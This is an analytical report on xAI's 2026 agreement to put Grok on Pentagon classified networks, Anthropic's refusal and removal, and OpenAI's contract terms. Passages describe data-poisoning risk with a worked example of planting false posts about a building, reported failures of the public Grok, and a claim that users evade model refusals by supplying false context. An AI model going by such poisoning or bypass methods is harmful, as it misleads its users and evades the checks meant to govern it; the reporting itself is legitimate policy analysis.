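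The most specific official claims about Grok's classified role came from a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over gas turbines that xAI was running without air pollution permits at a data centre in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department sided with xAI. It told the judge that Grok was one of only three models suited to critical operations on secret and top-secret networks, and that the military had used Grok in its campaign against Iran, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. The Decoder reported that the claim about the networks came from a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

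The government was arguing that a court should not cut off Grok's electricity, so it had a strong reason to make Grok sound indispensable. But inventing a wartime use in a court filing would have been risky, so the agreement had probably led to some real use within about four months.

### What the dates rule out

The order of events eliminates the simplest version of the causal claim.

| Date | xAI | Anthropic |
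|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Receives an award of up to $200 million | Receives an award of up to $200 million |
| September 2025 | – | Hears the demand for "all lawful uses", by its own account |
| December 2025 | Signs for GenAI.mil and promises models for classified work | Discusses exceptions to its limits with Michael |
| January 2026 | Hegseth announces Grok for GenAI.mil | Hegseth makes the any-lawful-use clause official policy |
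| 14 February | An official says that one unnamed rival has accepted the clause | Axios reports that the Pentagon may cut it off |
| 19 February | A source names the rival as xAI | – |
| 23 February | News breaks that it has signed for classified systems | News breaks that Hegseth has summoned Amodei |
| 24 February | – | Receives the ultimatum |
| 26 February | – | Publishes its final refusal |

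xAI signed before the ultimatum and before Amodei's statement of 26 February, so neither can have caused the agreement. Engadget's "after Anthropic refused" is accurate only if it refers to the months in which Anthropic had been resisting the clause.

That longer resistance is harder to rule out as a cause, because nearly everything xAI gained came after it began. When xAI promised on 22 December to supply models for classified work, the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic since the fall, and the tense conversation about missile defence was less than three weeks old. Officials may already have been looking for a supplier that would not argue. Hegseth's January speech also came after the dispute began and included an apparent swipe at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon's plans were independent of the dispute. Only the July 2025 award clearly came before it.

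### Whether the refusal caused the agreement

If the refusal caused the agreement, xAI would not have got one had Anthropic accepted the clause. The best argument that the refusal was the cause is that the Pentagon needed a replacement before it dropped Anthropic. Claude was the only model in regular use on the classified systems, and the official who threatened on 14 February to cut Anthropic off also said there would have to be "an orderly replacement". The Pentagon had held contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI since the previous summer, but none of the three had begun classified work under them by mid-February. xAI signed its classified agreement only when the quarrel with Anthropic became serious.

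Getting Claude onto classified networks took well over a year of partnerships and security checks, so going seven months without a second supplier was not unusual.

The Pentagon also wanted more than one AI supplier, which gave it a reason to sign xAI even if Claude stayed. It had given awards to four companies in 2025 and planned to put all four on GenAI.mil. In August 2026 an official told Vincent that the Pentagon was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier that is costly to leave. By then the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic, and the policy of using several suppliers had become a convenient justification, but the four awards show that the Pentagon was already following it before the dispute.

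If Anthropic had dropped both restrictions in December 2025, Claude would have stayed on the classified networks and probably joined GenAI.mil. xAI would still have had its 2025 contract and its interest in military work, and Hegseth would still have wanted the leading models on every network. Since the terms were acceptable to both sides, xAI and the Pentagon would probably still have reached an agreement for classified use at some point in 2026.

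The refusal therefore probably did not cause the agreement. This judgement might change if evidence emerged that the Pentagon had decided against putting Grok on classified systems, or had shelved the idea, before its dispute with Anthropic began. Several agencies had concerns about Grok's security, so this is possible, but there is no public evidence of it.

The refusal is also not needed to explain why xAI signed before OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon insisted on the same clause with all three, and xAI accepted it while the other two were still negotiating. If the Pentagon had been willing to accept limits like Anthropic's, xAI's readiness to accept the clause would have given it much less of an advantage.

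Anthropic's resistance may have helped xAI indirectly by encouraging Hegseth to turn a negotiating demand into a written rule, which favoured the company that objected to it least. The timing of his January memorandum makes this plausible, but he was also trying to remove many other restrictions on military AI.

Musk's political connections may have helped xAI independently of Anthropic's refusal. xAI's surprising inclusion in the 2025 awards and Hegseth's decision to announce Grok at SpaceX give this some support. The communications that Warren requested in March might show whether the connections mattered. Until they are public, xAI's willingness to accept the clause is enough to explain why the Pentagon found the company easy to deal with.

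### Whether the refusal hastened it

The refusal more likely brought the agreement forward. On 19 February, Axios reported that the talks to bring all three rivals onto classified systems had become "more urgent" as the Pentagon considered how to replace Claude. Four days later, it reported that officials were speeding up the talks with Google and OpenAI. One source said the Pentagon had contacted OpenAI "to reignite talks with a new sense of urgency".

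Urgency could greatly speed up a deal. On 23 February a source said that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal", but they finalised one on 27 February. Google, which the Times had described as close to a deal, did not sign until 27 April. So the Pentagon's haste did not determine when a company would sign, and the timing of xAI's agreement could have had as much to do with xAI as with Anthropic.

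There is less evidence about xAI itself. By 14 February it had accepted the clause, which was the hard part for the other companies, and news of the signed contract came nine days later. The date when the two sides began drafting is not public. They might have been working on the contract since December, when xAI first mentioned classified work, so the agreement may not have been as quick as it sounds.

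Hegseth was also trying to speed up all of the Pentagon's work on AI. In the January speech he gave Stanley's team 30 days to set measures of how fast the Pentagon was deploying AI, with reports at least monthly after that. He said the Pentagon would treat slow contracting and testing as "operational risks". This pressure gave officials good reason to sign a willing supplier in February, whatever Anthropic did.

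The dispute may have brought xAI's agreement forward by up to four and a half months. This rough estimate assumes that xAI would otherwise have signed for classified work by 8 July, Hegseth's deadline for officials to put the any-lawful-use clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Grok's long delay in reaching GenAI.mil shows how slowly the Pentagon could move when it was in no hurry, but it is weak evidence of a larger effect because the delay came after the Pentagon had signed that agreement in December.

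The timing of the Iran campaign is a reason to think that work on Grok began before the reported signing. The campaign started less than a week after the signing and within hours of the orders against Anthropic. A model normally has to pass months of security checks before it can run on classified networks, so if the military used Grok there in the first weeks of the campaign, engineers must already have been preparing it for some time. But the government might have waived some of those checks, or used Grok only later in the campaign.

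### Whether the refusal made it matter more

The evidence is much stronger that the refusal made the agreement more important. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had been on good terms, the agreement would have given military users a second model. It would have earned xAI some money and drawn criticism because of Grok's record, but no one's operations would have depended on it.

By 23 February, the Pentagon was threatening to remove Claude, which its analysts and planners used. Grok became a possible replacement, and Axios presented it as one on the day the news broke. Four days later, Trump and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Grok could take on a larger role without a change to xAI's contract, although officials doubted that it could do all of Claude's work.

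The dispute also made xAI's acceptance of the "all lawful use" clause useful as a precedent. OpenAI and Google were still deciding whether to accept it for classified work, and the Pentagon could now point to a frontier lab that had. One source admitted to Axios that the public quarrel with Anthropic was a helpful signal to the other companies, which could see both what xAI gained by agreeing and how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for refusing.

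Abdullahi's "direct expense" is also partly right in this sense, because xAI gained importance as Anthropic lost its place. But Anthropic lost it because of the Pentagon's orders of 27 February, and xAI already had its agreement by then.

### How the agreement strengthened Hegseth's hand

xAI's agreement may also have influenced the confrontation with Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used* summarises Times reporting that Pentagon officials hoped to use the xAI agreement, and one they expected with Google, to press Anthropic into lifting its safeguards. The Times reported a similar hope in May, when the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight companies. Warren took this as a sign that the Pentagon was using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic.

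Both reports rely on unnamed officials, but what Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February supports them. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The day before, newspapers had reported that one of those vendors had signed an agreement for classified work. Officials may have wanted Amodei to read the news before he arrived, though the timing could also have been a coincidence.

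The agreement helped Hegseth by shortening the time the Pentagon would need to replace Claude, which made a threat to leave Anthropic more believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon would need three months to negotiate with a new supplier and six months to test its model and move users across. Replacing Claude would take nine months if no other company had signed, but six with xAI already under contract.

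xAI's agreement also weakened an argument Anthropic might have made. Until xAI signed, Anthropic could have said that no leading AI company had agreed to put its model on classified systems without limits of its own. That would have suggested that the Pentagon's demand was unreasonable, or at least that the Pentagon would have to compromise with someone. Anthropic could no longer argue that the Pentagon had no alternative after xAI signed, though it could still defend its limits as right.

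The advantage was limited because Hegseth's officials openly admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. Amodei could read those admissions in the same Axios articles that reported that xAI had signed. He had already offered to help with a handover, so the threat of replacement by Grok was unlikely to change his mind, and it did not.

xAI's agreement probably mattered more for what it allowed the Pentagon to do to itself. Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would eventually deprive the military of Claude, and that would have been reckless if no other leading AI company had agreed to classified work. With xAI signed, Hegseth could make the threat knowing that the Pentagon would have something to fall back on, even if it was worse. By the Friday deadline, Michael also had the framework of a deal with OpenAI, which made the threat easier still to carry out.

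## Whether Grok could take Claude's place

xAI's agreement allowed the Pentagon to run Grok on classified systems, but Grok was probably not doing any work there when the company signed. Days later, the military went to war in Iran using Claude. By October 2026 the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude. Grok had taken over some of its work, alongside OpenAI's models, but there is very little public evidence about how well it performs.

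### From contract to working model

A model needs security approval before anyone can use it on a classified network, and the process is slow and expensive. Anthropic's clearance as a company took 18 months. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, cited "the enormous resources required for initial certification" in a June 2026 sworn statement quoted by The Debrief.

Someone then has to install a copy of Grok, supplied by xAI, on computers inside the secure network. Classified networks have no open link to the internet, so their users cannot send questions to xAI's own servers. Claude's copies never changed after installation, and Grok's presumably don't either. If xAI releases a better Grok, classified users keep the old one until the Pentagon has approved and installed the new one.

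The Pentagon also tests each new model on prompts that resemble real tasks, but small differences between models are hard to detect this way. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions from past intelligence work, and one gets 180 right and the other 172. The gap is four percentage points, but the margin of error on it is about six, so the second model might be just as good. Measuring a gap this small reliably would take many hundreds of questions, each with an expert-checked answer.

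Connecting Grok to contractors' software was probably the hardest part of replacing Claude. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Palantir's most important product for this is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combines data from many sources and recommends possible combat moves, and Claude became part of it in late 2024. Stanley has described using it to identify a target, plan a course of action and carry it out, "all from one system".

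Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude with another model. Maven used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows that engineers had built with Claude, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Palantir had good reason to rebuild quickly, because its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

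A workflow can fail with a new model even if the model is good. A ten-step workflow might have the model read reports, extract locations, put them in a fixed format and pass them to a map. If Claude completes each step correctly 99% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 90% of the time. If a new model manages only 97% per step because the engineers wrote the instructions for Claude, the workflow succeeds about 74% of the time. Engineers can close most of that gap by rewriting the instructions, but they have to do this for every workflow and test the result.

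Users have to adjust too. An analyst who has worked with Claude for a year has some idea of which answers to double-check, but that experience is of limited use with Grok, which will make different mistakes.

### What officials conceded in February

Pentagon officials knew most of this when they threatened Anthropic. They admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace it or how long that would take. Another official had said that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Before the 24 February meeting, a defence official explained why the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic: "The problem for these guys is they are that good."

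One source told Axios that Claude led its rivals in several applications relevant to the military, including offensive cyber operations, and that Gemini was seen as a potential replacement if Google reached a deal. Google did not sign for classified work until late April. In February, the Pentagon therefore had a contract with xAI, despite being unsure about Grok, but no contract for classified work with Google, whose model seemed a likelier substitute.

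These remarks came from anonymous officials and sources, who gave no test results. But the officials were trying to make Anthropic back down, so they had good reason to play down their dependence on Claude, which makes their admissions more credible.

### Warnings from inside the government

The most serious warnings about Grok came from government staff who had examined it. The public knows about them mainly from a Wall Street Journal article of 27 February 2026, which Warren quoted at length in her March letter to Hegseth.

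The National Security Agency (NSA) found in a classified review that Grok posed security concerns that other models did not. The General Services Administration also raised concerns. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety, then stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become "an afterthought" in the rush to expand the Pentagon's use of AI.

The NSA review is probably the best evidence on this question, because the agency has the expertise to find such flaws and had no obvious commercial stake in the answer. But the review is classified, so outsiders cannot judge it. Nobody has published its method, which version of Grok the agency examined or how serious the flaws were, and xAI may have fixed some of them since.

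People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting also told the Journal that recent tests showed it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model by slipping false or biased material into the data it depends on. They gave no figures.

Suppose an enemy wants the US military to mistake a school for a barracks. It sets up several hundred social media accounts and uses them to post for months about soldiers at its address. If a company later trains a model on those posts, the model may treat the claim as common knowledge. An analyst who asks about the building would then get a confident wrong answer with no sign of its source.

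This risk could be greater for Grok than for its rivals because of its ties to X, where anyone can post. The Pentagon had advertised information from X as a benefit of using Grok for unclassified work. Cutting a model off from the internet keeps out new posts but doesn't remove false material it absorbed in training. According to The Debrief, Stanley described the military's version, the Grok Gov Model, as a derivative of xAI's commercial products. It could therefore inherit such flaws, though xAI or the Pentagon may have trained it further to correct them.

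### Grok's record with the public

Warren's letter and a report copied in NBC News Clone's *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's access to classified networks* list several failures of the public version of Grok. Some of these failures reveal much more than others about the military version.

| When | What happened | Relevance to military use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok gave users advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks | Moderate: its refusals were weak, but military users need different refusals |
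| July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic messages after a technical update | Moderate: an update can change behaviour badly, but the Pentagon should test each version first |
| August 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of private conversations turned up in Google results | Low for the model itself, since a classified network is closed to search engines |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexual images, more than 23,000 of them of children | Low for text analysis, but it reflects on xAI's care in releasing products |

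The images Grok generated had the widest consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the European Union's data privacy office began looking into X. In August 2026 a class action accused xAI of training Grok on real images of child abuse and letting users generate more (Johnson, 2026, *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*). Musk had said he was aware of "literally zero" such images created through Grok. In February he called similar moves by the Paris prosecutor's office "a political attack".

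Pentagon spokesman Parnell responded to Warren's concerns by saying that no single prompt defines a model's operational capability, Attack of the Fanboy reported. He was right that a handful of shocking answers from a public chatbot cannot measure how well a model analyses intelligence. But his reply does not address the NSA's review or the data-poisoning tests, which Warren had also cited and which involved more than single prompts.

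Musk has promoted Grok as more permissive than its rivals. That is part of what makes it a risky public product, but it might appeal to the military. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial Claude because soldiers and spies have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons and violence. A model that rarely refuses could save them time, but it could also help someone break the law, even under a contract that allows only lawful uses.

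In March, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing and evaluation. In July, she asked what tests the Pentagon used to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and how it chose a model for a task. The Pentagon has not published an answer. The public Grok's scores on commercial benchmarks would be only a rough guide to the military version's performance, because they come from different tasks and don't involve the software that connects a military model to its data.

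### When Grok began classified work

In March the Pentagon described Grok as "onboarded but not yet being used", according to Claw Times, a minor news site. Grok had therefore cleared some of the early steps within about three weeks of the news that xAI had signed. That was fast compared with Anthropic's experience, and suggests that xAI had begun preparing before February or that the Pentagon had simplified the process. But "onboarded" is vague and might mean little more than that Grok was listed in the Pentagon's system as an approved supplier.

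On 1 May, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX and seven other companies covering Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the companies were already under contract and others were finalising the details. The announcements gave no date for when any of the models would be available.

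The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But on 15 June the Justice Department filed Stanley's sworn statement in the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines. He wrote that the military had deployed Grok in Maven to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

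Both accounts can be true, since the Pentagon could have been using Grok in Maven while testing it for other systems. If the March description was also correct, Grok began its classified work between mid-March and mid-June. It reached the unclassified GenAI.mil only on 31 August, as Vincent reported, so Grok was helping to choose military targets before most Pentagon staff could use it for office work.

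### The claim about the Iran strikes

Stanley's statement attracted attention for a different reason. In *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, Terrill (2026) reported that US forces had used Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war in Iran. The Debrief went further and wrote that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles.

Stanley's own wording was more careful. He wrote that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" to carry out the strikes within 96 hours. MSS is the Maven Smart System, and "frontier workflows" could mean workflows that used any leading company's model. He then called the result a testament to the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible. He did not quite say that Grok was involved in those strikes, though a reader would naturally conclude that it was. He also did not explain how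 operators had used Grok in combat, and a report republished by Spill noted that he gave no specific dates for its use.

Grok is unlikely to have been involved in the opening strikes. The campaign began within hours of the orders against Anthropic on 27 February, so its first four days ended in early March. About two weeks later, the Pentagon still said Grok was not in use. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the attack. L'Orient Today describes Maven as a programme that Claude initially powered and Grok later joined.

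So Stanley was probably crediting Grok with some of what Maven had done with Claude. He might have meant a different 96 hours later in the campaign, or the March description might have been out of date. But he was writing in support of a motion to protect Grok's electricity supply, which gave him a reason to make Grok's role sound as large as he honestly could. If Claude did the work in those first days, the strikes also do not show that engineers had been installing Grok before xAI signed its agreement.

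Stanley also wrote that Maven's users processed nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and he put the total at about 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages. Because Maven ran other models as well, this figure measures how heavily the military relies on language models in general, not on Grok specifically.

xAI made a stronger claim in October. On the 12th it told a federal appeals court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). It did not name the conflict. Its lawyers cited declarations from the lower court, so the claim may rest largely on Stanley's statement and should not count as independent confirmation. The Justice Department again cited the military's use of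 Grok in a filing on 23 October, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported.

These statements establish that Grok was being used in Maven by June, including for targeting, but not whether it was drafting intelligence summaries, ranking possible targets or doing something else. Each of those uses carries a different risk.

xAI also wrote in October that its data centres near Memphis support Claude and Gemini as well as Grok. Its parent company was therefore competing with Anthropic for military work while its computers helped to run Anthropic's product.

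### How well Grok has performed

Michael gave the closest thing to a public assessment at a meeting with reporters on 10 September. He said people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok "way faster than both of them", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said each model had different strengths, depending on the mission.

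Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he was hardly neutral, and he gave no numbers. The comparison was probably also unfair to Claude. A copy of Claude on a classified network stays the same until someone installs a new version, and the Pentagon had little reason to update a product it was removing. Users may have been comparing a summer version of ChatGPT with a version of Claude from the previous winter.

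Even taken at face value, his remark does not favour Grok very much. He said ChatGPT was better liked and praised Grok only for its speed. Speed is valuable when a model must read thousands of messages or an operator is waiting for a reply. It matters less if people or aircraft are the bottleneck. Legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, quoted in The Debrief, wrote that US Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour in Iran. The 2,000 strikes in 96 hours work out at about 21 an hour. If both figures are accurate, the software was already proposing targets nearly 50 times as fast as the military was hitting them, so a quicker model would have added little.

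A faster model's work could also be harder for people to check. Dorsey and Moffett warned that such systems add "new layers of abstraction between decision-makers and the consequences of their actions". They noted that reported civilian deaths in the war had reached as many as 1,700 by May. Nobody has attributed those deaths to Grok or Claude, and the number of munitions fired does not show how many hit the right target. Outsiders would need the error rate to judge either model, and the Pentagon has not released it.

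Stanley wrote that Grok had features "found in no other frontier AI model". If so, Grok may be irreplaceable for a few tasks, much as officials had said of Claude. But the claim is hard to assess without knowing what the features are.

A comparison from outside the classified networks suggests that the choice of model may matter less than the software around it. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official complained that they could not build agents or connect the platform to email and other software. GenAI.mil had only just added Grok, so the complaint was mostly about the platform. The complaint about agents also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's claim in May that its staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" there.

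### Removing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer formalised the six-month phase-out in a memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That made the deadline 1 September. The memo also told officials to take Anthropic off the lists and marketplaces they buy technology from, and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

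The military kept relying on Claude in the meantime. A week after the memo, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews that his company was "still in the middle of all this".

An injunction in the California case blocked enforcement of the orders against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, which it continued to do. By 10 September, Michael was telling reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. He said all of the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, but he did not say whether the 90% referred to users, systems or tasks.

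The Pentagon stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products in early October, according to a BBC story summarised in Korean by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had planned to finish phasing them out by the end of August, but Claude was embedded in too many systems. The Korean headline names only OpenAI and Google as the replacements, but the article also lists xAI among the companies with which the Pentagon had expanded its work. It adds that the military's use of OpenAI's tools had recently grown.

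Replacing Claude took about seven months. The Pentagon was determined to finish and still missed its deadline by about five weeks, which supports the officials who said in February that Claude would be very difficult to replace. The process also shows that Claude was replaceable. Palantir apparently moved Maven, the most demanding case, by early summer, during or soon after a war.

Anthropic's refusal gave xAI an opening, but OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of xAI, so Grok did not have to replace Claude alone. Grok might have managed the whole job if no other model had been available, but the Pentagon did not have to test that. By September, it was matching different models to different missions. Michael said that month that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company changes so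 often.

### The government's interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected users a model called Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access.

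On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. The court record describes the talks as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news reports said that the White House budget office was drawing up rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA were already using it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's products weeks earlier. The court found in August that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in a range of sensitive settings.

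Mythos was attractive for its cyber capabilities, which had also made Claude hard to replace. A source told Axios in February that Claude was ahead of its rivals in offensive cyber operations, and Breaking Defense reported in May that Mythos was said to have significant capabilities for cyber warfare. None of the Pentagon's new suppliers, including xAI, seems to have had a model that the NSA considered good enough to use instead of Mythos.

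The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the most awkward for the Pentagon, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the March memo covered all the Pentagon's systems. The court noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would seek such work from a company it considered an intolerable risk. The government might have argued that testing a model on software flaws is safer than running it inside a weapons system, or that some capabilities justify an exception. It is unclear whether the NSA stopped using Mythos when the rest of the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in October. If it did not, it was still using an Anthropic model after finding particular security concerns in Grok, which was supposed to help replace Anthropic's products.

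## The terms other suppliers reached with the Pentagon

OpenAI had told its staff it would push for the same two limits as Anthropic. Late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic, Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement reflected the company's principles, which rule out mass surveillance within the United States and call for "human responsibility for the use of force", even with autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The contract's wording suggests that the Pentagon did not fully accept those principles, and so gave OpenAI less than it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

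### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published extracts from the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a demand that Anthropic had refused. The next clauses cover weapons and surveillance.

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from letting a model independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A similar rule covers other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. The weapons clause has no effect where nothing requires human control. The Pentagon's directive, which Warren quoted in her July letter, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not say that a person must approve each strike. Warren noted that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.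 A fully autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's review might therefore comply with OpenAI's contract but would still violate Anthropic's ban.

On surveillance, the original text required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and several other authorities. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon believes it may buy Americans' location records without a warrant. On that view, an office could have bought the records and used OpenAI's model to analyse them, as long as it followed some internal rule.

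### Restating the law and adding to it

Suppose a contract bans "unlawful surveillance", and a Pentagon office wants a model to identify the owners of 5 million phones from purchased records. If the Pentagon's lawyers consider this legal, the ban would not stop the project. A ban on "surveillance that was unlawful on 1 March 2026" would not stop it either, but would keep covering the same activities if Congress later loosened the law. Only a clause such as "no bulk analysis of purchased records about Americans" would block the project now. All three clauses are invented, but the first resembles OpenAI's original terms and the third resembles what Anthropic wanted.

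A clause that restates the law has some value because it makes illegal use a breach of contract too. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, and it could do so even if the people under surveillance never learned enough to sue, as might happen. But the company would have to find out about the use and then disagree with the Pentagon's lawyers about what the law allows.

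OpenAI says its contract goes further, because it refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today" and would hold the Pentagon to those versions even if the rules later change. The published extracts only partly support this. They date the weapons directive to January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it means whatever the policy is at the time. This began to matter in practice in June, when the president ordered a revision of the directive. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

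### The amendment of 2 March

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that OpenAI soon admitted the agreement looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March, OpenAI published additional language stating that, consistent with applicable laws, its models "shall not be intentionally used" to carry out surveillance of Americans at home. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

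The mention of commercial data is surprising because three days earlier the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to delete a phrase about analysing such data in bulk, and the talks had stalled over it. Either the Pentagon considered OpenAI's version weaker, or it was willing to grant OpenAI a term it would not grant Anthropic.

The wording is weaker. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the caveat about intent a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even call it "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson has a possible conflict of interest, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the government has used such words evasively before.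 In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

Anthropic's phrase would probably have blocked even a search of purchased records for one foreign spy. Under OpenAI's clause, an office could defend that search by saying it was deliberately tracking only the spy. It would be harder to claim that profiling everyone in the records by name was unintentional. OpenAI's amended contract therefore probably forbids such profiling, the plainest version of what Amodei feared, if the Pentagon reads "surveillance" in its ordinary sense.

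OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This restriction would go well beyond existing law, but it does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told a critic on X that she was not obliged to share the contract's language. She also wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercial data at scale, although it had been doing so for years.

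OpenAI's terms were less settled than the announcements implied. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that, according to Axios' sources on 3 March, nobody had formally signed the revised agreement. The next day another OpenAI official, Connie LaRossa, said the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reported that the two sides had a three-month implementation period to work out technical protections and particular uses.

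### The safeguards OpenAI said it would run

OpenAI based much of its case on engineering. It promised to run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. It would also operate a "safety stack", a set of protections around the model that includes classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as permitted or forbidden. OpenAI staff with security clearances would help the government use the models, and its safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI said these measures would let it independently verify that the Pentagon was respecting its limits.

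Before the announcement, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) described similar proposals and suggested that the Pentagon might object, as it had to Anthropic's, that they gave a private company too much influence. OpenAI says the Pentagon accepted them. If so, OpenAI would have more practical control over its model than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

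This counts against the theory that the Pentagon objected only to limits a supplier would control. A filter run by OpenAI could block a lawful request mid-operation, which is what officials said they feared from Anthropic. Officials may have expected to resolve such blocks as technical faults, since OpenAI had already agreed to allow every lawful use. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

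The documents released so far do not confirm how much control OpenAI has. According to Biddle, its engineers may work even at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, but the contract describes their job as helping government staff use the system. Any power to monitor those staff would probably be in the oversight section, which the government redacted.

Another document shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer built-in restrictions. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), it describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says no active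 contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The version dated 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text, so outsiders cannot check whether the phrase is there.

A low refusal rate would not prove that a model had no safeguards. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. But the Pentagon's request is directly relevant to OpenAI's claim that its refusal to remove technical protections was an advantage over rivals.

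### Amodei's memo and OpenAI's reply

Amodei attacked the agreement in his leaked memo of 27 February and called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its decision or whether the data it is analysing describes Americans, and that users can often get around its refusals by giving it false information about the data.

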